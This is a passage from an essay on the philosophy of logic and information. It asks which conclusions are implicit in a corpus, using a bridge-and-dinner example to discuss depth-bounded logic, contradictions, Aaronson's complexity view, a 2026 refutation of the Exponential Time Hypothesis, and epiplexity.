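Dummett's answer relies on this difference between a direct way of establishing something and a shortcut. A deduction is legitimate if it establishes only what the direct way could also establish, and useful because it lets people skip the direct way. This account works well for Königsberg. It is harder to apply to a theorem about all whole numbers, since nobody could check every number. A defender then has to explain which proofs count as direct. Pinto concludes that Dummett does not reconcile legitimacy with usefulness.

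Pinto attributes to Dummett the argument that every step of a proof must be slightly informative, because a thousand uninformative steps could not add up to a surprising proof. This contradicts the common view that each step is trivial and only the whole is surprising. The seating puzzle suggests another explanation for why hard proofs can surprise us. Each elimination is easy to check once somebody has written it down, but it is harder to choose which possibility to eliminate next and to remember what has already been done. A reader who only checks the steps avoids most of that work.

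The Czech logician Marie Duží (2006), in *Informativnost matematických či analyticky pravdivých tvrzení a paradox inference*, draws a different distinction, between empirical information, which concerns the state of the world, and the analytic content of a sentence. She takes the meaning of a sentence to be a structured procedure, roughly a recipe for working out whether the sentence is true or false. "17 × 19" and "323" refer to the same number, but only the first involves multiplying. A valid conclusion adds no empirical information to its premises, but it can contain a procedure that they lack, and so be new in that respect. This explains how people can learn different things from two equivalent sentences. By itself, though, the distinction seems to count too much as new. "Lind designed the bridge and Lind designed the bridge" has a different structure from sentence 1 of the corpus, but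 nobody learns anything from it.

In *To Explain Deduction*, Prawitz (2017) restates Dummett's task as explaining what gives a deduction its power to produce knowledge. Lewis Carroll had already shown, in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that adding premises cannot give a deduction this power. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if those two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise adds this as a third premise, but still asks why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end.

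The extra premises don't help, because the original argument didn't need them if it was valid, and if it was invalid, the first one Achilles added was false. The Tortoise fails to make the inference, which is an act and not another sentence to accept. Similarly, if someone added every logic textbook to a training corpus made up of the eight Tarn sentences, a person or a model would still have to work out from the text who sat in seat 4.

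### A corpus that contradicts itself

All of this assumed that the reader leaves out sentences 4 and 5, which contradict each other about Lind's fee. If they stay in, classical logic gives the following proof:

1. Lind took a fee for the design (from sentence 4).
2. So Lind took a fee or the bridge is made of glass, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. Lind took no fee for the design (sentence 5).
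4. So the bridge is made of glass.

Logicians call this explosion. Any other sentence could take the place of the one about glass, including "The bridge is not made of glass". So if "implicit" means "entailed", every sentence is implicit in these eight.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure also fails for contradictions. A contradiction has probability 0, which makes its information infinite. They accepted this, and remarked that a contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) lists this result and the scandal of deduction as the two main philosophical problems for their theory. With contradictory data, the subtraction that gave 2 − 2 for Dahl and Ek would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

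Real training corpora normally contain contradictions. Web text includes old population figures beside new ones, both sides of lawsuits, misprints, and novels set in real cities. Some of the contradictions disappear once the reader adds dates and places. One could try to remove the rest by treating the corpus as a record of what people wrote, since "one page reports a fee" and "another page denies it" are consistent. But the corpus then entails only that a page names Ingrid Lind as the bridge's designer. To conclude that she designed it, a reader has to assume that the page is reliable.

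Another option is to change the logic. Relevance logicians, who require an argument's premises to bear on its conclusion, reject explosion and usually block the last step of the proof. That step has the same form as the argument about Dahl and Ek. The solution to the seating puzzle also uses this form, since Lind had seat 1, 2 or 3, could not have had 1 or 2, and so had 3. A logic that rejects the form entirely blocks the conclusion about the glass bridge, but it also blocks the seating order unless it adds conditions under which the form is safe to use.

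In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a repair that keeps classical logic and applies it to consistent parts of the data. Their method uses maximal consistent subsets, which are sets of sentences from the corpus that contain no contradiction, but where adding any other sentence from the corpus would create one. The Tarn corpus has exactly two, one without sentence 4 and one without sentence 5. On the cautious version, a conclusion follows from the corpus if every such subset entails it, while on the bold version it follows if at least one does.

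The cautious version gives sensible results here. Both subsets entail who the designer was, how long the spans were and what the seating order was, and neither entails anything about glass. The cautious version rightly leaves the fee open, although both subsets entail that Lind took either 9,000 crowns or nothing. On the bold version, "Lind was paid" and "Lind was not paid" both follow, but their combination doesn't, because no single subset entails both.

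Unfortunately, the results depend on how the text is divided into sentences. An editor could join sentences 2 and 4 with "and" to read "The bridge has two spans, one of 140 metres and one of 95 metres, and Lind took a fee of 9,000 crowns for the design". The information would be the same, but a subset that keeps sentence 5 would have to drop the whole new sentence, including the spans, so the cautious version would no longer yield the length of 235 metres.

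The number of subsets is also a problem, because it doubles with each independent pair of contradictory sentences. Three hundred such pairs produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A method could avoid listing them all, but it would still have to test sentences for consistency, which has no known fast solution in general.

A more serious problem is that the method ignores how many sources support a sentence and how good they are. If one careless page denies that Lind designed the bridge, the cautious version cannot conclude that she did, even if a thousand other pages and the original contract name her. Almost every claim is denied somewhere on the internet, so few interesting conclusions would survive. The bold version is too permissive and accepts any conspiracy theory that is internally consistent. A sensible reader would prefer the subsets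 that keep the most reliable sentences. This requires a standard of reliability, which the reader must either bring to the corpus or infer from which sources have tended to agree, and inferring it from past agreement is induction.

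## Logics that count the work of inference

Entailment has no degrees, so the length of the two spans and the seating order of the ten guests are equally implicit in the Tarn corpus. Some logicians have tried to grade conclusions by how much reasoning it takes to reach them. Hintikka, who coined the phrase "scandal of deduction", made an early attempt in the 1960s and 1970s.

### New individuals in a proof

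Hintikka proposed counting how many people or things a reasoner has to consider together. Suppose all we know about the opening dinner is that every guest toasted some guest. This premise relates two people at a time. Now take any guest, Ann, who toasted someone, say Bo. Bo is a guest too, so he toasted someone, say Cy (who may turn out to be Ann again). It follows that somebody toasted a person who toasted somebody, but a reasoner has to bring in a third individual to see this. D'Agostino and Larese explain in *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction* that Hintikka called such inferences synthetic, Kant's word for judgements that add something instead of merely analysing what is there. A geometer does something similar when drawing extra lines to prove a theorem about a triangle.

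To turn this into a measure, Hintikka considered all the descriptions of the world that one can give while considering a fixed number of individuals together. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that a reasoner can find only by considering more individuals. In surface information, such a description counts as a possibility until its contradiction is found. As the reasoner considers more individuals and eliminates contradictory descriptions, the premises leave fewer possibilities open, and their surface information grows. Depth information is the limit of this process, when every contradictory description has been eliminated. It coincides with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, so deduction never increases it.

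The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected that this covers too few deductions, and D'Agostino and Floridi agree. The measure can grow only in some arguments about relations, such as who toasted whom. It never grows in arguments like "All men are mortal; the Duke is a man; so the Duke is mortal", or in propositional logic, which deals with whole sentences joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". Hintikka accepted that propositional logic was uninformative, since a truth table can settle any argument in it. But the seating puzzle is a propositional argument. The corpus names all ten guests, so deducing the seating order introduces nobody new and adds no surface information.

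### Reasoning without suppositions

D'Agostino and Floridi therefore built their scale for propositional logic. They begin with a difference between truth and information. In classical logic, "Dahl or Ek was late" is true only if one of the two sentences it joins is true. Someone can nevertheless have the information that Dahl or Ek was late without having the information that Dahl was, or that Ek was. So D'Agostino and Floridi replace the usual definitions of "or" and the other logical words with rules about the information a person actually has. The main ones are these:

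| Information a reasoner has | What follows |
|---|---|
| P and Q | P; also Q |
| P; Q | P and Q |
| P | P or Q |
| P or Q; not P | Q |
| If P then Q; P | Q |
| If P then Q; not Q | not P |
| Not both P and Q; P | not Q |

Any conclusion these rules yield is implicit in the premises at depth 0. The earlier argument that Ek was late, because Dahl or Ek was late and Dahl was not, uses the fourth rule once. An argument at depth 0 can be long, and D'Agostino and Floridi give one that takes eleven steps from seven premises. They compare such steps to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one option for a cell. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows at depth 0 in time that grows with the square of the length of the argument.

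The rules leave out a common kind of reasoning. Suppose that P or Q is true, that R is true if P is, and that R is true if Q is. Then R must be true, but the rules above don't let us derive it. The natural proof supposes P and gets R, then supposes Q and gets R again. Each supposition temporarily adds information that the premises don't contain. D'Agostino and Floridi call this virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear and quickly vanish. They also compare the reasoner to two-dimensional creatures who want to lay a triangle on top of its mirror image. To show that the triangles match, the creatures would have to lift one of them out of the plane and put it back.

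No sentence is true by logic alone at depth 0. Even "Ek was late or Ek was not late" needs a supposition, because its proof has no premises to start from.

By contrast, the proof that the Tarn Bridge is made of glass uses only rules from the table. D'Agostino and Floridi suggest rejecting any proof that relies on both a sentence and its denial, and treating it as a sign that something is wrong with the premises. A computer can spot such proofs quickly. If a contradiction in a corpus can be exposed only by making suppositions, it doesn't allow such proofs at depth 0. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone reasoning from web text, although the contradiction about Lind's fee can be found without any suppositions.

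### Suppositions inside suppositions

At higher depths, a reasoner can make suppositions again, but can hold only a limited number at once. An atomic sentence is one that contains no smaller sentences, such as "Ek was late".

A conclusion follows at depth *k* if a reasoner can reach it by adding sentences one at a time. Each added sentence must follow at depth *k* − 1 both from assuming that some atomic sentence is true and from assuming that that same sentence is false.

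At depth 1, a reasoner may suppose something and draw consequences by the basic rules, but must drop the supposition before making another. At depth 2, they may make a second supposition while the first is still in force. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, describe this as limiting the nested uses of the single principle that every sentence is either true or false.

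A short example needs one supposition of each kind. Let P be "Dahl was late" and Q be "Ek was late".

1. P or Q (premise).
2. P or not Q (premise).
3. Suppose Q. Then "not Q" is false, so line 2 gives P.
4. Suppose not Q instead. Then line 1 gives P.
5. P follows in both cases, so it follows without either supposition.

The rules for depth 0 don't apply here, because they yield one side of an "or" sentence only when the other side is known to be false. Reaching the conclusion takes a single case split, so it lies at depth 1.

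D'Agostino and Floridi give the cost of checking whether a conclusion follows at depth *k* as at most on the order of *n*^(2*k*+2) steps, where *n* is the number of symbols in the argument. For an argument of a thousand symbols, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take up to the following times, ignoring constant factors:

| Depth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *n*² | a thousandth of a second |
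| 1 | *n*⁴ | 17 minutes |
| 2 | *n*⁶ | 32 years |
| 3 | *n*⁸ | 32 million years |

These are upper limits, and a good program will often be much faster. The limit at each fixed depth is polynomial, which is the usual standard for problems computers can solve in practice, though the table shows how generous that standard is. Each increase in depth makes more arguments provable, and all the depths together give classical propositional logic, for which the limit is exponential.

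### The depth of the seating puzzle

To apply this to the Tarn dinner, we first have to translate the puzzle into propositional logic. There are a hundred atomic sentences, one for each combination of guest and seat, such as "Lind sat in seat 3". We add that every guest had one seat and every seat one guest. Each constraint becomes a set of sentences listing the permitted seats. For example, "Ek sat somewhere to the right of Lind" becomes "If Ek sat in seat 5, Lind sat in seat 1, 2, 3 or 4", and so on for the other seats. Nobody can sit to the left of seat 1, so for that seat we write "Ek did not sit in seat 1".

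The rules for depth 0 then place Ek, Cole, Holm and Iversen in seats 10, 9, 8 and 7. They also narrow Lind's seat down to 1, 2 or 3, but yield nothing further.

At depth 1, a reasoner can suppose that Lind had seat 1, which fails as before because it leaves no seat for Falk. If the reasoner instead supposes that Lind had seat 2, only seats 5 and 6 are left for Gran, and either one leaves no permitted seat for Dahl. The reasoner can show this with the basic rules, without a further supposition about Gran. So Lind had seat 3, and the reasoner can now place everyone else using the same rules.

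The reasoner drops the first supposition before making the second, so the seating order lies at depth 1, no deeper than the five-line argument about Dahl and Ek, though most people would find the seating puzzle far harder. D'Agostino and Floridi limit only how deeply suppositions nest, not how many a proof uses or how many steps follow each one. *Tractable Depth-Bounded Approximations to FDE*, a later work in the same programme, proposes that an inference gets harder for both people and computers the more often it needs virtual information. This suggests counting suppositions as well as measuring how deeply they nest, which would at least rank the seating puzzle above the shorter argument. Neither measure includes the work of deciding what to suppose, and a solver who starts by supposing things about Gran may waste a lot of time.

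The scale does improve on entailment, which is all-or-nothing. It shows exactly where a reasoner who cannot handle suppositions will stop, after seating four of the ten guests.

### Adding "all" and "some"

*Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2021) combines this scale with Hintikka's concern for new individuals by extending the scale to first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". As before, only one rule uses temporary assumptions, and nesting that rule increases the depth. This produces a series of increasingly strong logics. For each of them, a mechanical procedure, though not necessarily a fast one, can decide whether a conclusion follows. No such procedure exists for first-order logic as a whole.

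*Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) develops an account of what it means to have the information that "all" and "some" sentences convey. According to D'Agostino and Larese, some rules in this extension only analyse the information at hand, while others bring new individuals into the argument. The approach also measures how many individuals a reasoner must consider together, which they regard as an improvement on Hintikka's count. The argument about toasts would therefore count as requiring inferential work, even though it involves no case split.

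### Explicit and implicit belief

Other logicians draw the line between explicit and implicit differently. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque defined a person's implicit beliefs as everything that follows from their explicit ones in classical logic. For explicit belief he used a weaker logic, which allows situations where a sentence is both true and false, or neither. In a situation where Dahl was both late and not late, "Dahl or Ek was late" and "Dahl was not late" are both true, whether or not Ek was late. So in this logic a person can explicitly believe both sentences without explicitly believing that Ek was late.

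D'Agostino and Floridi place that same conclusion at depth 0. The two accounts also disagree in the other direction. From "Dahl was late, or Ek and Falk both were", it follows that Dahl or Ek was late and that Dahl or Falk was late. On Levesque's account, anyone who explicitly believes the premise explicitly believes this conclusion, but D'Agostino and Floridi's rules require a case split to reach it. Both accounts can be defended, but anyone who calls one of these conclusions "merely implicit" has to say which account they mean.

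Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took another approach in 1988. In their awareness logic, a person explicitly believes a sentence if they believe it implicitly and are also aware of it. Being aware of a sentence might mean having the concepts it uses, or being able to work out its truth in the time available. A person can be aware of any set of sentences, which makes the logic very flexible but leaves its users to explain why a person is aware of one consequence and not another.

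Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare awareness with three other approaches. The simplest lists the sentences a person knows. Another gives the person an algorithm and counts them as knowing whatever it can establish. The third includes impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail, among the situations the person cannot rule out. Halpern and Pucella also discuss how to choose between these approaches for a given purpose, a question they think others have largely ignored. For a trained model, the algorithmic approach seems the most useful, because it makes the extraction procedure part of the definition.

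The philosopher Mark Jago uses impossible worlds in *The Content of Deduction* (2013) to distinguish informative deductions from uninformative ones. A world where Lind had seat 2 and all twelve constraints held is impossible, but it looks possible until somebody tries to find a seat for Gran, so ruling it out is informative. A world where Dahl or Ek was late and neither of them was is obviously impossible, so ruling it out is uninformative. Jago argues that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of world, so while many deductions are clear cases, for some there is no fact of the matter about whether they are informative. This fits ordinary judgements well, and it suggests that research will never find an exact number of steps at which a conclusion stops being obvious.

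### Does depth depend on the rules?

The main objection to all such scales is that they measure a proof system as much as an argument. In their own paper, for example, D'Agostino and Floridi consider an alternative on which a conclusion follows if the basic rules derive a contradiction from the premises and the denial of the conclusion. The argument from "P or Q" and "P or not Q" to P then needs no case split, because denying P gives Q by the first premise and "not Q" by the second. So the standard example of a depth-1 inference moves to depth 0 on this definition.

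They decline to adopt it because it doesn't let reasoners build on their results. A conclusion might follow from the premises, and a second conclusion from the premises and the first, without the second following from the premises alone. This is a good reason for rejecting it as a definition of a logic, but a less persuasive one for rejecting it as a description of what a person or a model finds easy, since proving something by supposing the opposite is a fairly ordinary skill.

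Some other systems have no such scale. The logician Gerhard Gentzen devised one in the 1930s that includes a rule called cut, which lets a proof go through an intermediate result. Gentzen proved that any proof using cut can be rewritten without it, though the new proof is sometimes much longer. According to *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*, limiting the use of cut in such a system therefore produces no series of logics like D'Agostino and Floridi's. The ordinary rules for words like "or" bring in virtual information even when cut is banned.

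The depth of a conclusion also depends on how we translate the corpus. Suppose we translate "Ek sat somewhere to the right of Lind" into a list of forbidden pairs, such as "Ek did not have seat 1 while Lind had seat 4", instead of a list of permitted seats. The information is the same, but to show that Ek was not in seat 1, a reasoner now has to suppose that he was and find that this leaves no seat for Lind. The conclusion that Ek had seat 10 therefore moves from depth 0 to depth 1. Similarly, adding "Lind sat in seat 3" to the corpus moves the whole seating order to depth 0, even though the corpus already entailed that sentence and so entails nothing new.

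The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives a more dramatic example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the principle that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole. Anyone who can count sees this at once. But if we translate it into propositional logic, with one atomic sentence for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a program that works by trying cases will run for an astronomically long time. In D'Agostino and Floridi's system, the number of nested suppositions grows with the number of holes. So how deep the principle is depends on whether the reasoner can count.

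D'Agostino and Floridi can reply that their starting point is not arbitrary. Among systems whose rules each introduce or eliminate a single logical word, theirs is the strongest that does not use virtual information. Also, if P ≠ NP, no choice of rules gives a fast and sound method that reaches every valid conclusion, though different methods will miss different ones. The objection refutes the idea that each conclusion has one true depth, but some conclusions can still be harder than others for a given reasoner to reach.

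Any cut-off would still be arbitrary, because there is no mathematical reason to count a conclusion at depth 2 as implicit but not one at depth 3. The simplest solution is to report the depth without setting a cut-off. For example, the claim that the seating order is implicit at depth 1, under a stated translation, is exact and others can check it.

### Knowing how to find the answer

Aaronson approaches the problem from the theory of computation, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but most of them get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, even though the answer contains the same information. This makes it unclear whether they know the factors.

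Aaronson argues that the question is badly posed, because much of knowledge is knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish, for instance, isn't the same as having a list of facts about it. Multiplying 43 by 37 and factoring 1,591 belong to different families, and a person can know a fast method for the first without knowing one for the second.

If someone can compute two things efficiently, they can presumably also feed the result of one into the other, and so on without end. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham showed that such rules need not produce a perfect reasoner. He started from simple operations such as addition and multiplication. He then allowed operations to be combined, and allowed one to be repeated many times provided its output never grows longer than its input. These rules generate exactly the functions that a computer can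 calculate in polynomial time. Somebody can therefore know how to do everything that follows by Cobham's rules and still be unable to play perfect chess on boards of every size, which provably takes longer.

Aaronson discusses three objections to his own proposal. One is that it only moves the problem, since it doesn't explain how people who can compute something learn that they can. Another is that each question belongs to many families. It is hard in general to tell whether a large number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself), but 432,150 is easy because it ends in 0. Similarly, the seating puzzle belongs to the family of puzzles that a solver can finish at depth 1, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. It also belongs to the family of all puzzles about seating guests in a row so that no two enemies sit together, which is as hard as any problem whose solutions are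 easy to check. Aaronson answers that a person knows the answer to a question if they have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

The third objection is that the theory covers only what happens as problems grow without limit. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which nobody could carry out, but the theory counts it as efficient because the number is fixed. Aaronson accepts that complexity theory has not solved the problem of omniscience, and claims only that it handles the limiting case well. Even so, his proposal suggests a better test of a model than a single seating puzzle, which the model may solve by guessing or because it has seen the answer. If it solves many new puzzles of increasing size, it very probably has a method.

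### A faster way to test arguments

All these estimates of difficulty rest partly on beliefs about what computers can do, and in October 2026 one of those beliefs turned out to be false. A propositional argument is valid if its premises and the denial of its conclusion can't all be true together, so one can test the argument by checking whether they can. The standard version of this problem is 3-SAT. It consists of conditions that each offer three alternatives, such as "P or Q or not R", and the task is to determine whether the atomic sentences can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every condition.

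Trying all the possibilities for *n* atomic sentences takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis is that there is some fixed number *c* greater than 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. If this is true, cleverer methods might make *c* smaller but could never eliminate exponential growth.

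An OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, at most

> 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

where *O* hides a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(*cn*) for every *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of its own models had found such an algorithm on 16 October, without human input. Both results come with proofs that a computer has checked.

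Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 atomic sentences and conditions, which is more than any computer could ever store. For any argument that people or models will actually meet, the algorithm is therefore no better than a truth table.

The refutation also leaves P versus NP open, because a polynomial method for 3-SAT would have to be enormously faster than the new one. Computational Complexity adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT makes it much larger. D'Agostino and Floridi's argument that propositional logic is informative is unaffected, since it relied on P ≠ NP, not the stronger hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't change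 the depth of the seating puzzle, which depends only on the rules and the translation.

The refutation changes how hard people should believe 3-SAT to be, and by extension how much work they should think it can take to derive a conclusion from its premises. It followed from the ordinary axioms of mathematics all along, yet nobody found it for 27 years. According to Cook (2026), a month after the announcements Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They had the advantage of knowing that the hypothesis was false, and they used ChatGPT extensively. Still, their proof shows that a result can look out of reach for decades and need only 18 pages. A proof's length puts an upper limit on how much work the conclusion requires, while a long failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence that it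 requires a lot.

Part of the case for P ≠ NP is of this weaker kind. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a list of reasons for believing it, written two years earlier. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed, which the list's author admits is not mathematical evidence. The second, which he finds more convincing, is that a fast method for this one problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he also says the answer might matter less in practice than people assume. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs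 handle the problems people care about.

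## Whether computing can add information

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two theorems that seem to show that processing data cannot increase information, and argues that they are a poor guide to what a model can learn. Because a computer produces a trained model by processing training data, a sceptic can cite the theorems to argue that deriving a conclusion adds no information, however much work it takes.

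### What the two theorems limit

One of them is the data processing inequality:

> *I*(*Y*;*W*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*W*)

Here *W* is whatever someone wants to know about, *X* is the data they have collected, and *Y* is anything they or a machine produce from *X*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*W*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The inequality holds whenever *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*, even if the processing involves chance.

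Let *W* be the true seating order at the Tarn Bridge dinner. The twelve constraints provide about 21.8 bits of information about *W*, enough to determine it. A solver's written solution also contains 21.8 bits about *W*, the most that can be derived from the constraints. Now let *W* be the answer to whether Lind took a fee. If sentences 4 and 5 are equally credible, the corpus leaves the chances even, and no amount of processing can improve on that without outside evidence, such as Lind's bank records.

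The inequality therefore limits how much information *Y* can contain about *W*, but *Y* can also contain other information. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes this point about a chain of messages, in which a later message can contain new information, but none of it is about an earlier message. A program that appends a thousand coin tosses to the Tarn corpus produces a thousand new bits, none of them about the bridge. For a trained model, *X* has to include the training data, the design of the learning algorithm, the user's prompt and anything the model looks up, because facts about *W* can reach the output through any of them.

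The other theorem concerns individual objects instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a very short program prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million, since there is no pattern to exploit. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, whatever *x* is. The theorem is

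> *K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *f* is any procedure that a computer can carry out, *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for it, and *c* is a constant. It holds because one way to print *f*(*x*) is to run the shortest program for *x* and feed the result into the shortest program for *f*. The constant covers the few instructions that join the two.

Finzi and colleagues apply this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, and a program can generate the random numbers used in training from a short seed. The finished network must therefore have a low Kolmogorov complexity, however long the training ran. Yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. They argue that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of learning because it implies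 that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

### Why a short program is not enough

Kolmogorov complexity also suggests a definition of "implicit". Let *K*(*C*|*D*) be the length of the shortest program that prints the conclusion *C* when it receives the data *D* as input. The definition would then be:

> *C* is implicit in *D* if *K*(*C*|*D*) is small.

This criterion counts far too many conclusions as implicit in the training data, though it is appealing because it treats copying, arithmetic and deduction alike and replaces a vague word with a number.

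A program can list all possible strings in order of length and run a proof checker, such as Lean, on each one. The blogger kothasuhas, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, uses such a program to show that the set of all theorems Lean can check has a very short description. If *D* is a book that states Fermat's last theorem, and *C* is the first proof of it that the search finds, then *K*(*C*|*D*) is small, because the program needs only the checker, the search loop and a note of where the theorem appears in the book. The same is true of every provable statement. By this definition, a proof of Fermat's last theorem was implicit in any book that stated the theorem, centuries before Wiles proved it. But if the shortest formal proof were a million bits long, the program would have to check about 2^1,000,000 strings to reach it.

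A program can also ignore *D* and just print *C*. "The bridge is made of glass." has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each, and the instruction to print it adds little. Any length limit high enough to allow a program containing a whole proof checker also allows this one, so every short sentence would count as implicit in every corpus. Even for the seating order, the shortest program probably just prints the ten names, because a program that could read the constraints and solve them would be longer. A small *K*(*C*|*D*) therefore doesn't show that *C* is related to *D*.

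Measuring how much *D* shortens the program, *K*(*C*) − *K*(*C*|*D*), only partly repairs the definition. It excludes the sentence about glass, because the Tarn corpus barely shortens the program that prints it. But it still counts the proof as implicit in the book, because without the book, the search program would have to contain a statement of Fermat's last theorem. That statement is all that distinguishes this search from a search for any other proof.

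The definition lacks a limit on time. Aaronson describes the same difficulty in physics in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. To compute the state of a simple system after *t* steps, a program needs little more than the number *t*, which takes about log *t* bits to write down. The program therefore hardly gets longer as the system becomes more disordered, but it takes longer to run. If we exclude programs that take too long, the shortest remaining program gets much longer as *t* increases.

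### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit to an older idea, the two-part code. Imagine sending somebody a dataset in as few bits as possible. We first send a program *P* that assigns a probability to every dataset that might have occurred. We then send the actual dataset in a code based on those probabilities, in which an outcome with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The average total is

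> |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over the datasets that the source *X* might produce. A longer program may predict the data better and so shorten the message that follows.

We consider only programs that finish within *T* steps and choose the one with the lowest total. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, *S*ₜ(*X*), which measures the structure that an observer with *T* steps can extract. The average length of the remaining message is the time-bounded entropy, *H*ₜ(*X*), which measures the part that still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have low epiplexity because no program does better than one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. An alternating pattern also has low epiplexity because a short program predicts it perfectly.

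A pseudorandom generator shows how far these measures can depart from the older ones. It is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output a million:

| Measure | Value for the output |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (average uncertainty, given unlimited time) | at most 128 bits |
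| Kolmogorov complexity | at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator |
| Time-bounded entropy | almost 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

An observer with unlimited time can try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and keep the one that produces the right output. At a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

The proof for the fast observer is short. Suppose a fast program *P* could encode some strings in at least 20 bits fewer than coin tosses need. Because *P*'s probabilities add up to 1, at most one string in 2²⁰, or about a million, can be one of these. Coin tosses therefore rarely produce such a string. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, *P* would provide a fast test for its output, and by definition no such test exists. The same reasoning covers savings of any size. When Finzi and colleagues add these up, they find that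 the time-bounded entropy is more than

> *n* − 2 − *nε*

where *n* is the length of the output and *ε* is the largest advantage any fast test has. If *ε* is one in a billion, this comes to more than 999,997 bits. Strictly speaking, the theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so the 128-bit case is only an illustration.

A deterministic program has thus turned 128 bits of apparent randomness into almost a million, though nobody learns much from the output. This contradicts neither of the older theorems, because the output contains no new information about the outside world and a short program still generates it.

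The example does show that implicitness can depend on direction. If a corpus contains the generator and the seed, a reader can quickly compute the last bit of the output. If the corpus instead contains the generator and the output, these almost certainly determine the seed, but no reader will ever find it.

### What models learned from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, since nobody can search through every possible program. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data, and it falls as the network learns. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much the network has absorbed. The area is small if the loss never falls or falls at once, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

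Their simplest experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row that the rule would produce after 48 steps.

| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
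|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite state to its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | copies its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both off; otherwise takes the opposite state to its left neighbour | high | low |
| 54 | switches if at least one neighbour is on | medium | high |

Rule 15 only shifted the pattern 48 places to the right, which the models learned quickly. They made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training. The three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run, yet rule 15 produced almost nothing to learn, rule 30 produced noise, and rule 54 produced structure.

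In every case the first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds 0 bits to the first. Applying rule 30 directly takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a laptop can do almost instantly, so Finzi and colleagues go too far in describing its output as intractable to predict with limited computation. The output was effectively random for models that had to produce the last row without writing out the rows in between.

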